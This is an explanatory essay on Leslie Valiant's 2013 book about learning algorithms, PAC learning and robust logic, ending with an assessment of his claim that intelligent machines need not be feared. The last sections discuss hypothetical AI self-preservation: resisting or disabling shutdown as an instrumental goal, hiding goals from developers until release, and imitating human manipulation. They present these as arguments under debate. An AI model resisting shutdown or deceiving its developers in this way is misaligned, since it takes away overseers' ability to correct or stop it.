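# Leslie Valiant's 2013 view of artificial intelligence: machines that learn, and whether to fear them

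## The book and its idea of an ecorithm

Leslie Valiant's *Probably Approximately Correct* (2013) is a book for general readers about learning, in living things and in machines. Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, laid the foundations of the mathematical theory of learning in a 1984 paper. The Association for Computing Machinery gave him its 2010 Turing Award for that theory and other work on computation, as the Harvard Gazette reported in *Leslie Valiant wins Turing Award* (2011). In the book he argues that evolution, human thought and machine intelligence all come from algorithms that learn from their surroundings. He concludes that engineers should build artificial intelligence by having machines learn, because most of what intelligence deals with has no theory that a programmer could work from. He also argues that people need not fear intelligent machines, because nothing will have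 given them the drive to survive that evolution gave living things.

### Coping without a theory

Valiant begins by distinguishing theoryful matters from theoryless ones. A matter is theoryful if the decision maker can predict it well from an explicit theory, typically a scientific or mathematical one. Planetary orbits are the standard example, because anyone can use Newton's laws to work out where a planet will be. A card player who calculates the odds on an opponent's hand also relies on an explicit theory. Everything else is theoryless, including job interviews and the choice of a life partner. No equation guarantees success in these, and nobody can list in advance all the facts that might matter.

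The same problem can be theoryful for one creature and theoryless for another. Gravity and mechanics are theoryful for a physicist, but Valiant presumes that a fish deals with the same forces without following any theory. Most people manage their household finances adequately in an economy they do not fully understand, and they often get by when the experts go wrong. A theoryless problem can still follow regular laws, as the water around the fish follows physics, but the creature facing the problem cannot use those laws.

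Valiant wonders why this coping works so well and how anything could have acquired the ability. His answer is learning, and he cites commercial software as evidence for this. By 2013 Amazon and Netflix were recommending books and films with algorithms trained on past data, though nobody has a theory of what a given customer will like. Banks were screening card payments in the same way. Valiant notes that a bank's engineers may have a good theory of their learning algorithm but still have no theory of fraud, because people keep inventing new kinds. The bank needs only the statistical edge it gets from the patterns the algorithm finds in old transactions.

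### Euclid's algorithm and an ecorithm

An algorithm is a well-defined step-by-step procedure, and the classic ones have all their expertise built in from the start. Valiant's example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In its modern form, the user divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is 0. For 42 and 30, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. The method works for every pair of numbers, and Euclid could foresee exactly how it would behave.

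An ecorithm is an algorithm that gains its competence by learning from an environment its designer does not fully know. Valiant coined the word from "algorithm" and the Greek *oikos*, meaning home. The programmer of a junk-mail filter, for example, need not know which words will identify next year's junk, because the filter learns them from messages its user has already sorted. Two copies of the same filter will end up with different rules in different inboxes. According to Valiant, the designer of an ecorithm can foresee that it will succeed without foreseeing the course it will take.

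He applies the word widely. A child who learns to tell apples from balls is running an ecorithm, and so is a species that adapts over generations, since he treats Darwinian evolution as a form of learning. He even argues that ecorithms must account for every coping mechanism in nature. His argument assumes that living things arose through concrete mechanisms. The Church-Turing hypothesis holds that a single notion of algorithm captures every mechanical process, and ecorithms include any such process that interacts with an environment.

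This conclusion is close to true by definition, as Valiant more or less admits. He writes that it holds "simply because we have defined ecorithms broadly enough", and he warns readers to be cautious about arguments of this sort. In a 2016 Quanta Magazine interview, *Searching for the Algorithms Underlying Life*, he defined learning more narrowly. He would not count a solar system or a crystal as learning, because a learner has to do some minimal computation and become more effective as a result.

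The theory has substance because it accounts for how much time and how many examples learning requires. An organism has a limited supply of both, so anyone who explains its abilities by learning has to show that the learning is feasible within those limits. Valiant therefore needed a definition of learning precise enough to calculate with.

### Probably approximately correct learning

Valiant had proposed a mathematical foundation for machine learning in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). Researchers had worked on the subject since the 1950s without agreeing on one. The award commentary in MacTutor's *Leslie Valiant receives the 2010 A M Turing Award* compares machine learning before 1984 to the theory of computation before Turing. When a program failed to learn something, a researcher could not tell whether the program was poor or the task impossible. Statisticians already had a theory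 of inference from samples, but it did not cover how much computation the inference required. Valiant's theory covered both. The Royal Society's *Professor Leslie Valiant FRS* credits him with the first definition of learning to reconcile feasible computation with interesting classes of logical rules.

The now-standard definition of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning starts with a set of possible cases, such as all the emails a person might receive, and a fixed probability distribution over them. A target rule gives the right answer for each case, which in this example is whether the person would call the email junk. The learner is given a class of rules that contains the target, but not the target itself or the distribution. It draws m examples independently from the distribution, each labeled with the right answer, and outputs its own rule, called the hypothesis.

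The error of the hypothesis is the probability that it gives the wrong answer on a new case from the same distribution. The hypothesis is approximately correct if its error is at most ε, a small number fixed in advance. No learner can achieve this every time, because the sample might be unrepresentative. The definition therefore requires the learner to produce an approximately correct hypothesis with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the allowed probability of failure.

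A class of rules is PAC learnable if one algorithm meets this standard for every target in the class, every distribution, and every ε and δ above zero. The number of examples and the running time may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. Polynomial growth is growth like n² or n³, and computer scientists treat it as the rough limit of what is feasible to compute.

Error here always means error on new cases. MacTutor gives the extreme example of a filter that treats a message as junk only if that message was marked as junk in its training set. The filter would classify every training message correctly but miss all new junk.

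Valiant used an urn to explain why a modest sample can be enough. Suppose the urn holds a vast number of marbles of S types, in unknown proportions, and someone wants a sample whose types account for all but 1 percent of the marbles. As long as the unseen types make up at least 1 percent of the urn, each draw has at least a 1 percent chance of turning up a new type. That can happen at most S times, so enough draws will almost certainly bring the unseen share below 1 percent. By his formula, 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough, where 1/h is both the share that may go unseen and the chance of failure. With ten types and h = 100, that is about 2,900 draws, however large the urn. The sample may miss some types, but they are rare enough to matter little.

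### A worked example

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who reviewed the book for SIAM News (2013), illustrates PAC learning with a learner that has to work out what a mammal is from labelled animals. Suppose, in a version of his example, that the learner records 20 yes-or-no features of each animal, such as whether it has hair, is warm-blooded, suckles its young, bears live young or flies. For each feature, the rule it seeks requires the feature to be present, requires it to be absent, or ignores it. Three options for each of 20 features make 3^20 possible rules, about 3.5 billion.

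The learner starts with all 40 conditions, including opposites such as "has hair" and "has no hair", or "flies" and "does not fly", so no animal could satisfy them all. It skips the examples that are not mammals, and for each mammal it strikes out every condition that the animal contradicts. If a dog comes first, the learner strikes out 20 conditions, and the other 20 describe that dog exactly. If a bat comes next, it strikes out "does not fly". The learner never strikes out a condition that belongs to the true rule, because every mammal meets those conditions. Its rule can therefore be too strict and exclude some mammals, but it can never include an animal that is not a mammal.

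The number of examples it needs follows from a short calculation. Call a rule bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad rule gives the right answer on one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and on m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If the class H contains |H| rules, the chance that any bad rule fits all m examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives

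m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For 3^20 rules, ln|H| is about 21.97. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, ln(1/δ) is about 4.61, and dividing the sum of the two logarithms by 0.05 gives just under 532. The starting rule, which no animal satisfies, adds one to |H| but doesn't change this result. So after 532 animals, the learner has at least a 99 percent chance of having a rule that misclassifies at most 5 percent of new animals. The 20 features allow over a million combinations, and the learner will have seen at most about one in 2,000 of them.

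Cutting δ a hundredfold, to 0.0001, raises the number of examples needed only to 624, and doubling the number of features raises it to 971. But cutting ε tenfold multiplies the number needed by ten. The method also needs little computation, at most 40 checks per animal or about 21,000 in all. A learner that tried the rules one by one would have 3.5 billion to test, or about 12 billion billion with 40 features.

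### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to the average over cases, not to any single case. For example, platypuses and echidnas are mammals that lay eggs. If the sample contains none of them, the learner keeps the condition "bears live young" and will reject every platypus it is shown. Its rule still counts as approximately correct because such animals are rare. A low error rate is therefore not enough for someone who cares much more about some cases than others.

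δ covers a different mishap, in which every mammal in the sample happens to be a platypus or an echidna and the learner concludes that mammals must lay eggs. Yet as Davis points out in SIAM News, that same conclusion would be approximately correct under a distribution that picked platypuses and echidnas 99.9 percent of the time. The learner needs no prior knowledge of the distribution, because its lessons and its test come from the same one.

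All of this therefore depends on the distribution staying the same. The textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* explicitly assumes that training and test examples come independently from the same distribution as the population. Valiant writes that nobody should expect or require good generalisation if the world suddenly changes. For example, when thieves invent a new kind of card fraud, a bank can no longer rely on an error rate calculated from old transactions. In a 2020 review, *Probably Approximately Correct by Leslie Valiant*, the chemist Joshua Schrier reports that Valiant uses the same point to criticise philosophers' thought experiments, which tend to involve unusual cases. Schrier adds the old puzzle of how many grains make a heap, where people's experience of obvious heaps and obvious non-heaps gives them little help in judging a pile in between.

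Some rules cannot feasibly be learned even in a stable world. A neighbour with a powerful computer may record the encrypted traffic of a home wireless connection for months and still extract nothing from it. Valiant had concluded in 1984 that if good ciphers exist, some functions that are easy to compute cannot be learned with a feasible amount of computation. The calculation for mammals also assumed that some rule of the stated form is exactly right. If no such rule is, finding the best available combination of features is, on standard assumptions, computationally intractable in general.

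Davis's main complaint is about the scope of PAC learning, which applies naturally to learning categories from labelled examples when the category has an exact or nearly exact definition. It does not fit a learner that sorts unlabelled things into groups for itself, and Davis objects that Valiant denies this idea any use in the study of natural learning. Valiant also remarks in passing that people may have figured out that each animal belongs to one species. Davis replies that they presumably learned this, and that it is not the kind of thing one learns from labelled members of a category. This is a good objection to PAC learning as a universal account of learning, but it does not affect the theorems. The idea of an ecorithm is also wider than PAC learning, since Valiant says that intelligent behaviour needs at least the capacity to reason as well as learn.

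### The place of machines in the book

The book has ten chapters. Chapters 1, 2 and 4 give background, and Chapter 3 introduces the theory of computation. Chapters 5, 6 and 7 present the main theory, covering learning, evolution and intelligence in turn. Chapter 7 includes robust logic, Valiant's scheme for reasoning with learned rules that are usually, but not always, true. Chapter 8 treats humans as ecorithms, Chapter 9 does the same for machines, and Chapter 10 discusses open questions.

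Chapter 9, subtitled "Why is artificial intelligence difficult to achieve?", runs from page 149 to page 166. Most of its sections cover machine learning, the source of that difficulty, and where the field might go next. The last section, "Need We Fear Artificial Intelligence?", starts on page 165 and is at most two pages long. In his summary at the front of the book, Valiant calls the suggestions in the final chapters "informal and more speculative", and neither of his claims about machines is as well established as the theorems in the earlier chapters.

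## The case for building AI by learning

Valiant's argument for learning starts from common sense. People can tell that a guest who keeps looking at the clock wants to leave, but there is no theory of such behavior that a programmer could write into a machine. Valiant retells a story about the mathematician John von Neumann, who told a 1947 computing conference that a dozen types of instruction were enough to express all of mathematics. Von Neumann said this should surprise nobody, because 1,000 words cover most situations in real life, and mathematics is only a small and very simple part of life. The audience laughed, but Valiant thinks von Neumann was right. The essential content of general relativity fits on one line, but most everyday knowledge has no such summary.

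Some engineers tried to write common sense down anyway, most famously in the Cyc project. In *Searching for Common Sense*, Matuszek, Witbrock and colleagues reported that after twenty years Cyc held enough hand-entered knowledge to begin adding more from the web. They believed that effective machine learning requires such a core first. Language models have since learned a wide range of everyday knowledge from text without a hand-entered core, which counts against that belief.

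Valiant also objects that hand-written rules fail when their assumptions don't hold. In Schrier's summary of Chapter 7, deductive logic and computer programs do not guarantee a correct answer if the model behind them is wrong. A learned rule needs no such model, and its user can estimate how often it fails. If a junk-mail filter misfiles 30 of 1,000 new messages, its error rate is probably close to 3 percent. An engineer can test a hand-written filter the same way, but if the result is bad, the engineer has to work out which assumption failed and rewrite the rule. A learning program can instead take the misfiled messages as further examples.

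### Four obstacles to machine reasoning

Valiant doesn't think learning is enough by itself. In a 2019 lecture at the University of Oxford, he illustrated this with the question of whether Aristotle had a mobile phone. Most people can answer it immediately, though nobody has read thousands of sentences about Aristotle's property. They seem to combine facts they learned separately, and Valiant wants machines to do the same. Chapter 7 of the book names four challenges for a machine that reasons: complexity, brittleness, semantics and grounding.

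Complexity is the problem of too many combinations. A program that reasons about how objects relate to each other may have to consider every pair or every triple. If order matters and repeats are allowed, seven objects give 49 pairs and 343 triples, and a thousand objects give a million pairs and a billion triples.

The old standard example of brittleness concerns Richard Nixon. If a machine's rules say that Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not, it can derive a contradiction about Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, as lecture slides from Northwestern University point out, so the machine could then prove false statements, such as that the moon is made of cheese.

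Semantics concerns what a rule claims. Logic textbooks use the sentence "all men are mortal", but Valiant points out that nobody has checked it throughout the universe. It is unclear what evidence would support such a rule, or how a learner could acquire it from a limited number of examples.

Grounding is the link between a symbol and the thing it stands for. A program can store the sentence "dogs like bones" and draw conclusions from it without being able to recognise a dog or a bone.

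### How robust logic works

Valiant proposed robust logic in a 2000 paper. *Implicitly Learning to Reason in First-Order Logic* (2019) calls that paper influential for recognising that learning should be integrated with deduction. The system's small working memory, which Valiant calls the mind's eye, holds a simplified scene with a few objects, some of their features and some relations between them. Keeping the scene small limits the number of combinations. Psychologists put the human limit at about seven items, and Valiant thinks a machine might manage 20 or 30.

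The words "all" and "some" refer only to objects in the scene. A rule therefore only has to hold usually, in scenes like those the learner has met, and the learner can test whether it does. Each concept has its own predictor, trained on labelled examples, so "bone" is tied to cases of bones. Valiant accepts contradictions. If the Nixon case matters, the learner will learn an exception for Nixon.

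A scene leaves most features unspecified, which helps with another old puzzle. People who are told that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies, then change their minds when they hear that Tweety is a penguin. This is hard to explain with a logic in which a valid conclusion stays valid whatever else one learns. Valiant's learner has met many scenes in which someone mentioned a bird without mentioning penguins. In most of them the bird could fly, because a speaker would normally say if it was a penguin. Adding the fact that Tweety is a penguin creates a different kind of scene, for which the learner can have a different prediction.

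Learned rules also differ in form from textbook implications. A logician might write that if x insulted y, and z likes y, then z will take revenge on x. That rule can be true even if it misses every act of revenge that has another cause. PAC learning counts those misses as errors, so the learner needs a list of alternative conditions that together cover roughly the cases where revenge occurs.

The system reasons by applying one rule to the scene, adding the result, and then applying another rule to the updated scene. Suppose the first rule infers from a description that someone lived in antiquity, and the second infers that a person who lived in antiquity had no phone. Each rule fails in 5 percent of scenes. Over 1,000 scenes, each fails about 50 times. The chain can go wrong only where at least one of them fails, which is at most 100 scenes, so its conclusion is right at least 90 percent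 of the time. If the failures are independent, a few of them fall on the same scenes and the figure is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent. The limit of 10 percent holds however the failures overlap. For a chain of k rules with error rates ε₁ to ε_k,

error of the conclusion ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k

The guarantee weakens quickly as chains get longer. If each rule has a 5 percent error, a chain of ten rules is guaranteed only 50 percent accuracy, and a chain of twenty has no guarantee at all. A guarantee of 90 percent for ten rules requires an error of at most 1 percent per rule. That takes five times as many training examples per rule as a 5 percent error, by the formula from the mammal example. The risk of an unlucky sample also adds up. If each of ten rules has a 1 percent chance of being worse than promised, the chance that at least one of them is can be as high as 10 percent.

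The sum also depends on Valiant's stated assumption that the second rule keeps its 5 percent error rate on scenes that the first rule has altered. PAC learning already requires the world to resemble the training examples, and here the system's intermediate conclusions must resemble them too. If the first rule tends to produce scenes unlike those examples, the second may fail far more often than it did in testing.

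### An experiment with missing words

In *Knowledge Infusion*, Valiant (2008) gave that name to the wider project of having machines learn rules from the world and reason with them while controlling errors. That year, he and the computer scientist Loizos Michael tested whether chaining learned rules adds anything to learning alone. The task was to guess a word missing from a sentence.

Valiant's Oxford lecture illustrated the task with headlines from an English-language Chinese newspaper. In one, pet owners would lavish more attention on their "pooches" in the year of the dog. He thought this would be easy for a pure learning system, because the web has tens of thousands of sentences containing both "pet owners" and "pooches". In another, China was becoming a maritime power by buying profitable "seaport terminals" around the world. He thought this one probably took some reasoning. Any system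 that had not seen the day's news could fail on a headline about the latest retail sales.

Michael and Valiant's experiment used sentences from the Wall Street Journal and about 260 fairly frequent target words. The baseline system predicted each missing word from the words near the gap and their parts of speech. The second system also learned rules about the world, using relations such as who did what to whom. For example, if a sentence described a bargain lowering something, that was evidence that the missing word was "price". The learning algorithm was close to a perceptron, a simple method that adds up weighted evidence and checks whether the total passes a threshold. The second system then chained its rules together.

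Chaining measurably improved the predictions. The gain was large for some words, but for others any effect was too small to distinguish from noise. Valiant cautiously concluded that reasoning can introduce its own errors and that learning from large amounts of data is hard to beat. The experiment was small enough to run on a laptop, used single sentences, and had a baseline that was simple by later standards. It is evidence that chaining can help a weak learner. Developers have since trained much larger networks to predict the next word, which is nearly the same task, and those networks perform very well without a separate system of chained rules.

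### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

A machine that learns from text can learn only what people have written down. In his 2016 interview with Quanta Magazine, Valiant said that some of the biggest remaining challenges for AI concern behaviour that people acquired through evolution, or as small children touching things and crawling around. For example, everyone knows what will happen if you squeeze a paper cup full of hot coffee, but he thought this information would be very hard to find on the internet. If it were there, a machine could learn it more easily.

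This explains why a field could have good learning algorithms and still make slow progress on common sense. The example is dated, since a current language model can explain that the cup will buckle and the coffee will spill. Either people had written down more than Valiant supposed, or the models can work it out from related facts. Neither explanation helps an engineer decide how firmly a robot hand should grip the cup, so the point about unwritten knowledge is stronger in robotics.

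Small children also learn a great deal without anyone labelling examples for them. In SIAM News, Davis criticised the scope of PAC learning and called the book's view of machine learning "disappointingly narrow". He said that Valiant forced other kinds of learning into the form of labelled categories, declared them unimportant or ignored them. Valiant did concede that learning from unlabelled examples, known as unsupervised learning, might have some value for machines. Davis also listed rival frameworks that the book never mentions, including Bayesian learning and minimum description length.

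Valiant partly answered this in his Oxford lecture. He uses "supervised" for any learning with feedback, whether or not there is a supervisor, and "unsupervised" only for learning with no feedback. Someone who looks around a lecture hall can learn the typical age of the audience without being told anyone's age, because they can already estimate ages and so supply the labels themselves. Part of the dispute is therefore about words. But Davis's example of species is harder to fit into Valiant's definition. Before anyone can learn to sort animals into species, someone has to come up with the idea of a species, by discovering that individual animals fall into groups whose members resemble one another and breed together.

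### How language models are trained

Language models are a practical test of this dispute. Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. In "the coffee is too hot to drink", the words before "drink" are the example and "drink" is the label. A passage of 1,000 tokens yields 999 labelled examples with no human labelling. Valiant was right that feedback could come without a supervisor, and text turned out to supply an enormous amount of it.

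Valiant (2026), in *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, counts this training as PAC learning, because developers train the model on some examples and test its predictions on others. The fit is looser than with mammals because there is no single right answer. "The coffee is too" can continue with "hot", "weak" or "expensive", so the model learns a probability for each possible continuation. Davis's point about exact definitions applies here. Valiant also acknowledges that nobody has characterised what makes natural language learnable, so the theory defines success but does not explain why these networks achieve it.

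PAC learning requires error to fall at least as fast as some fixed power of the effort grows. Researchers have measured how error falls with effort in language models, and in his Oxford lecture Valiant cited one curve with a power of only about 0.06. At that rate, halving the error takes roughly 100,000 times as much effort. If the error fell with the square root of effort, it would take only four times as much. The definition of PAC learning is broad enough to include both rates.

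After next-token training, developers use reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, people or programs score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A score is feedback in Valiant's broad sense, but unlike a label, it does not give the right answer. The model's behaviour also affects which cases it learns from, so the examples do not come from one fixed distribution, as the standard definition assumes they do. This stage looks more like his account of evolution, in which survival replaces a teacher's label.

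Standard PAC learning therefore doesn't cover all of this training, but that does little to weaken Valiant's practical advice. At every stage, the machine learns from examples or feedback, without a programmer writing down the rules of English or common sense.

### Reasoning by language models since 2024

Valiant was much less sure that such training could produce reasoning. In 2024 he told the physicist Sean Carroll, in *Leslie Valiant on Learning and Educability in Computers and People*, that developers train language models to predict the next token and that people were being generous when they credited the models with anything more. He said nobody had proved that the models reasoned, and he thought they quite likely did not. He expected future systems to contain many learned "boxes", perhaps trained on different data, with some way of chaining their conclusions. These systems would probably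 start in limited domains, because reasoning about everything would take too much computation.

*The Parameters of Educability* (2024) expresses the same view in terms of three abilities: learning from experience, taking in explicit teaching, and chaining together knowledge gained at different times. On this account, present-day AI has essentially only the first. That claim was already hard to defend in 2024, when a user could state a new rule in a prompt and often see the model apply it at once.

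His doubt no longer holds in mathematics. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People first translated the problems into formal language, and AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of that year's six problems, working in ordinary language. The setters already had solutions, but the problems were new, so the models could not copy answers from their training text. Whatever one calls the process, the models chained together many correct steps in a new situation.

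The proofs are good evidence for learning over programming, since no programmer supplied the steps, but they are much weaker evidence for robust logic. If each line of a 1,000-line Lean proof were a step in a chain of learned rules, guaranteeing 90 percent reliability for the whole proof would require an error rate of no more than one in 10,000 per line. Lean avoids this problem by checking every line with exact, hand-programmed logic. Valiant considers such logic too brittle for everyday knowledge, but brittleness is useful in a proof checker, which should reject a proof over a single mistake.

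Mathematics is also as theoryful as a subject can be, and von Neumann called it the simple part of life. A program can check a proof line by line, but not advice about a job interview. By his May 2026 paper, Valiant had partly revised his 2024 position. He accepted that most language models can say whether Aristotle owned a coffee machine, and presumed that they do it by chaining separately learned rules, as people do. He also counted "chain-of-thought" reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, as chaining. He still objected that no principle justifies trusting the content of what the models write, and that their reasoning is unreliable. Success at checkable proofs does not answer that objection for subjects that have no checker.

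As a remedy, Valiant proposes recoding text before training so that relationships become explicit. Suppose Bob insulted Joe, and Sue likes Joe. A language-analysis program would tag Bob as an insulter, Joe as both insulted and liked, and Sue as someone who likes. The rule about revenge then becomes a check for four tags in the right places. Valiant proves that such rules correspond to formulas in a class that is PAC learnable when the number of tags per condition is fixed. The proof covers scenes in which no relation occurs twice. If Joan also likes Bill, the tags don't record who likes whom, so the formula could wrongly predict that Joan will take revenge on Bob. Valiant expects a network trained and tested on real text to avoid such mistakes, but he reports no experiment with the new coding and says one is needed.

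The systems that now reason best are also built differently from the one Valiant described to Carroll. A language model typically chains its steps by calling the same large network repeatedly, whereas Valiant imagined many separately trained parts. He favors separate parts because each would have a measured error rate, so someone could calculate how far to trust the conclusion. A fair test would compare the two designs on everyday questions whose answers no program can check. The 2008 experiment is still the only evidence he cites that chaining learned rules in his way improves predictions.

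## The argument that machines will lack a drive to survive

Valiant's case against fearing intelligent machines fits into one short passage, which the blog On Memetics quoted in a critical post, *Memes and the "machines only do what you tell them to" fallacy* (2015). Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Living things are extremely good at surviving, because their ancestors came through billions of years and many millions of generations of selection.
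2. Intelligence is a separate capability. Robots could surpass people on a wide range of measures without using their intelligence to put their own survival ahead of people's.
3. People have no reason to give robots a history like that of living things.
4. So robots "will not resist being switched off" unless people do give them such a history.

Valiant adds that people have only limited fear of domesticated animals, and do not necessarily have to fear intelligent robots either.

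Some people who worry most about AI agree that intelligence and the will to live are separate. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach. He expected that an evolved alien would care about food, injury and predators, but thought an artificial mind need not care about them for their own sake.

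People may have a reason to make robots protect themselves. The owner of an expensive robot wants it to stay away from the stairs, and Isaac Asimov's fictional Third Law of Robotics requires robots to protect their own existence. But a robot can avoid stairs without resisting its owner, so Valiant needs only the narrower claim that nobody has a reason to make robots resist their owners.

The larger problem is that the premises show at most that one known source of a survival drive will be missing. A robot might still acquire the drive from another source, or resist shutdown for a reason unrelated to valuing survival.

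### How selection shapes a learner

Valiant's theory of evolvability gives the premise about living things a precise form. In *Evolvability* (2009), he treated Darwinian evolution as a restricted kind of PAC learning. Mutation proposes variants, and survival provides the feedback. For each set of conditions x that an organism may meet, an ideal function f gives the best response, and the organism's genes produce an actual response r. Both take the value +1 or −1. If D(x) is how often the conditions x occur, the organism's performance is

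Perf = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x)

which runs from −1, for an organism that is always wrong, to +1, for one that is always right.

Suppose a cell does best if it makes a certain protein only when sugar and oxygen are both present, and each is present half the time, independently of the other. The cell now makes the protein whenever there is sugar. It is wrong only when there is sugar but no oxygen, which happens a quarter of the time, so its performance is 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5. A mutant that also requires oxygen scores 1. A mutant that always makes the protein scores −0.5. A mutant that requires sugar and light, when light is irrelevant and also present half the time, still scores 0.5.

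In each generation, the model generates a limited number of mutants and estimates their performance from a limited number of experiences. If any mutants are clearly better than the current variant, one of them replaces it. Otherwise the model keeps a variant that is about as good as the current one. A class of ideal functions is evolvable if this process almost certainly gets close to perfect performance from any starting point, using polynomial numbers of mutants, experiences and generations. Valiant proved that rules like "sugar and oxygen" are evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally likely.

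Other rules can't evolve through selection. Suppose the best response is to make the protein when an odd number of conditions on some unknown list hold. A cell that uses the wrong list, even one with a single item missing, is right exactly half the time and scores 0, so selection doesn't favor it over a cell whose list is wrong in every item. A PAC learner given individual examples can find the right list by solving linear equations, as Lev Reyzin notes in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020).

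The difference is that evolution has no labelled examples to work from, only a rough measure of how well each variant does overall. Computer scientists call this learning from correlational statistical queries, in which the learner proposes a rule and finds out approximately how closely it correlates with the target. In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that, under Valiant's measure of performance, the evolvable classes are exactly those that can be learned in this way. Other measures can make evolution more powerful, as Feldman explains in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010).

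That result lends some support to Ernest Davis, who doubted in SIAM News that evolvability is a useful model of real evolution. He pointed out that small changes to the formulation can greatly change what is learnable. He also questioned whether the early chemistry of life was running an algorithm at all. But the argument about machines depends only on the broader point that feedback determines what a learner becomes good at, not on which classes are evolvable.

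The theory supports Valiant on that point. His 2013 conference abstract, *Biological Evolution as a Form of Learning*, described the targets of evolution as the functions of highest fitness. But the mathematics does not require f to be related to fitness. If a developer scores variants of a junk-mail filter on how well they sort messages, the same process produces a good sorter. Even a million generations would not make the filter more inclined to protect itself, because self-protection never improved its score.

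By the same reasoning, self-protection could appear without anyone asking for it. If a developer rewards a delivery robot only for delivering parcels, training will favour versions that avoid damage, because a broken robot can't make deliveries.

### Domesticated animals and domesticated machines

Domesticated animals are an awkward example for Valiant. Dogs, like wolves, have billions of years of selection for survival behind them, and they still look for food and run from danger. Since they have both the history and the drive to survive, they can't show that a creature without that history would lack the drive. The example shows something different, that people can live fairly safely alongside creatures that want to survive if people control which ones breed.

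In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compare AI development to dog breeding. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and owners often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Developers similarly decide which AI systems to build, copy and release, and are likely to drop those that seem selfish. GPT-5, for example, did not evolve from GPT-4 by natural selection.

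Boudry and Friederich do not think domestication guarantees safe machines. Some breeders wanted fighting dogs, and an army might want lethal machines. Domestication also ends when people lose control of breeding, as they largely have with house cats. If AI systems began to copy themselves unsupervised and the copies varied, blind selection could take over again. The machines would then acquire, without anyone deciding it, the kind of history that Valiant thought people had no reason to give them.

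Dogs also don't know what their breeders are selecting for, whereas an intelligent machine might find out and behave well only until it is released. Boudry and Friederich answer that a machine would already have to be selfish to want to deceive its breeders, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair reply if the question is how selfishness evolves. But it doesn't address the possibility that the machine is hiding something else, such as a goal its developers would want to change, and Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave that argument aside.

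The post on On Memetics makes a separate point about selection. Memes, which are units of culture such as songs, beliefs and rituals, also compete to be copied. Many have lasted for many generations and show adaptations for survival. The post predicts the same of intelligent machines, which are also products of culture.

Boudry and Friederich's account suggests a partial answer, since they think people can domesticate memes by deliberately choosing what to pass on. People mostly copy software because it is useful to them. This kind of selection might still favour a program that its users can't bear to give up, and such a program would outlast its rivals. But that would make a product line persistent, which is very different from making an individual machine block its off switch.

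### What a learning machine might pick up

Valiant's advice on how to build AI makes his reassurance harder to accept, because the designer of an ecorithm can't foresee how its learning will proceed. Feldman and Valiant described learning and evolution as adaptive processes that need no programmer or designer once they have started. So even if a designer never intended a machine to have a survival drive, the machine might still learn one.

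In *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the editor S. Abbas Raza reached much the same conclusion as Valiant with an argument that avoids this difficulty. He argued that only a fully Darwinian process could give a machine desires of its own. He considered two ways of building an AI, writing a large set of programs or copying the structure of the human brain, and thought that people would choose its values in both cases. He did not consider a machine that learns most of what it knows from data, the kind Valiant recommends.

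In the closing discussion of his 2009 paper, Valiant suggested that learning may be the only way to make large cognitive systems robust enough. Engineers who wanted human-level performance would then have to teach the machine what living things learned through evolution, as well as what individuals learn from experience. Much of that evolved knowledge concerns staying alive, so the engineers would be supplying a good part of the heritage that Valiant, in his 2013 book, saw no reason to supply.

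This is a tension but not quite a contradiction, because knowing about survival is different from wanting to survive. A machine can learn that people fear snakes without avoiding snakes itself. Valiant could say that the machine will act on such knowledge only if its feedback rewards doing so.

The line is harder to draw for language models, since they learn by imitating text in which people constantly try to stay alive. Boudry, who largely shares Valiant's view, concedes in an essay for Human Progress that models trained on human writing absorb the ways people lie and manipulate, and can start using them however hard developers try to prevent it. He considers this role-play with no stable motive behind it, but still thinks it is a good enough reason to deny today's AI agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts. The same concern applies to switching a machine off, because if the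 machine disables the switch, it makes little practical difference whether it is role-playing.

The PAC guarantee doesn't rule out a survival drive either, because it covers only average performance, and attempts to switch the machine off may be rare or absent in training. Valiant's argument requires that the data and feedback developers actually use won't produce such a drive, even if nobody sets out to create one. Whether that is true depends on the particular machine.

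### Self-preservation as a means to something else

A machine might resist shutdown even if it had no survival drive. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this objection before Valiant's book appeared, in a 2008 conference talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He asked his audience to imagine a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone turns it off, it can't play any more chess, so it should try to prevent that in order to pursue its goal. He thought the same reasoning would apply to any sufficiently powerful goal-seeking system, whether its builders used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

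Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", which he defined on his page for the underlying paper, *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he complained that people kept telling him his argument "only applies to evolved systems", a view close to Valiant's. He replied that evolution makes the drive to reproduce especially easy to see, but that the logic applies to anything trying to accomplish something, including companies and committees.

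Bostrom stated the condition more carefully. An agent has an instrumental reason to survive if it has a goal that extends into the future and could do more to achieve that goal by surviving. This holds even if its designers made sure it places no final value on its own survival.

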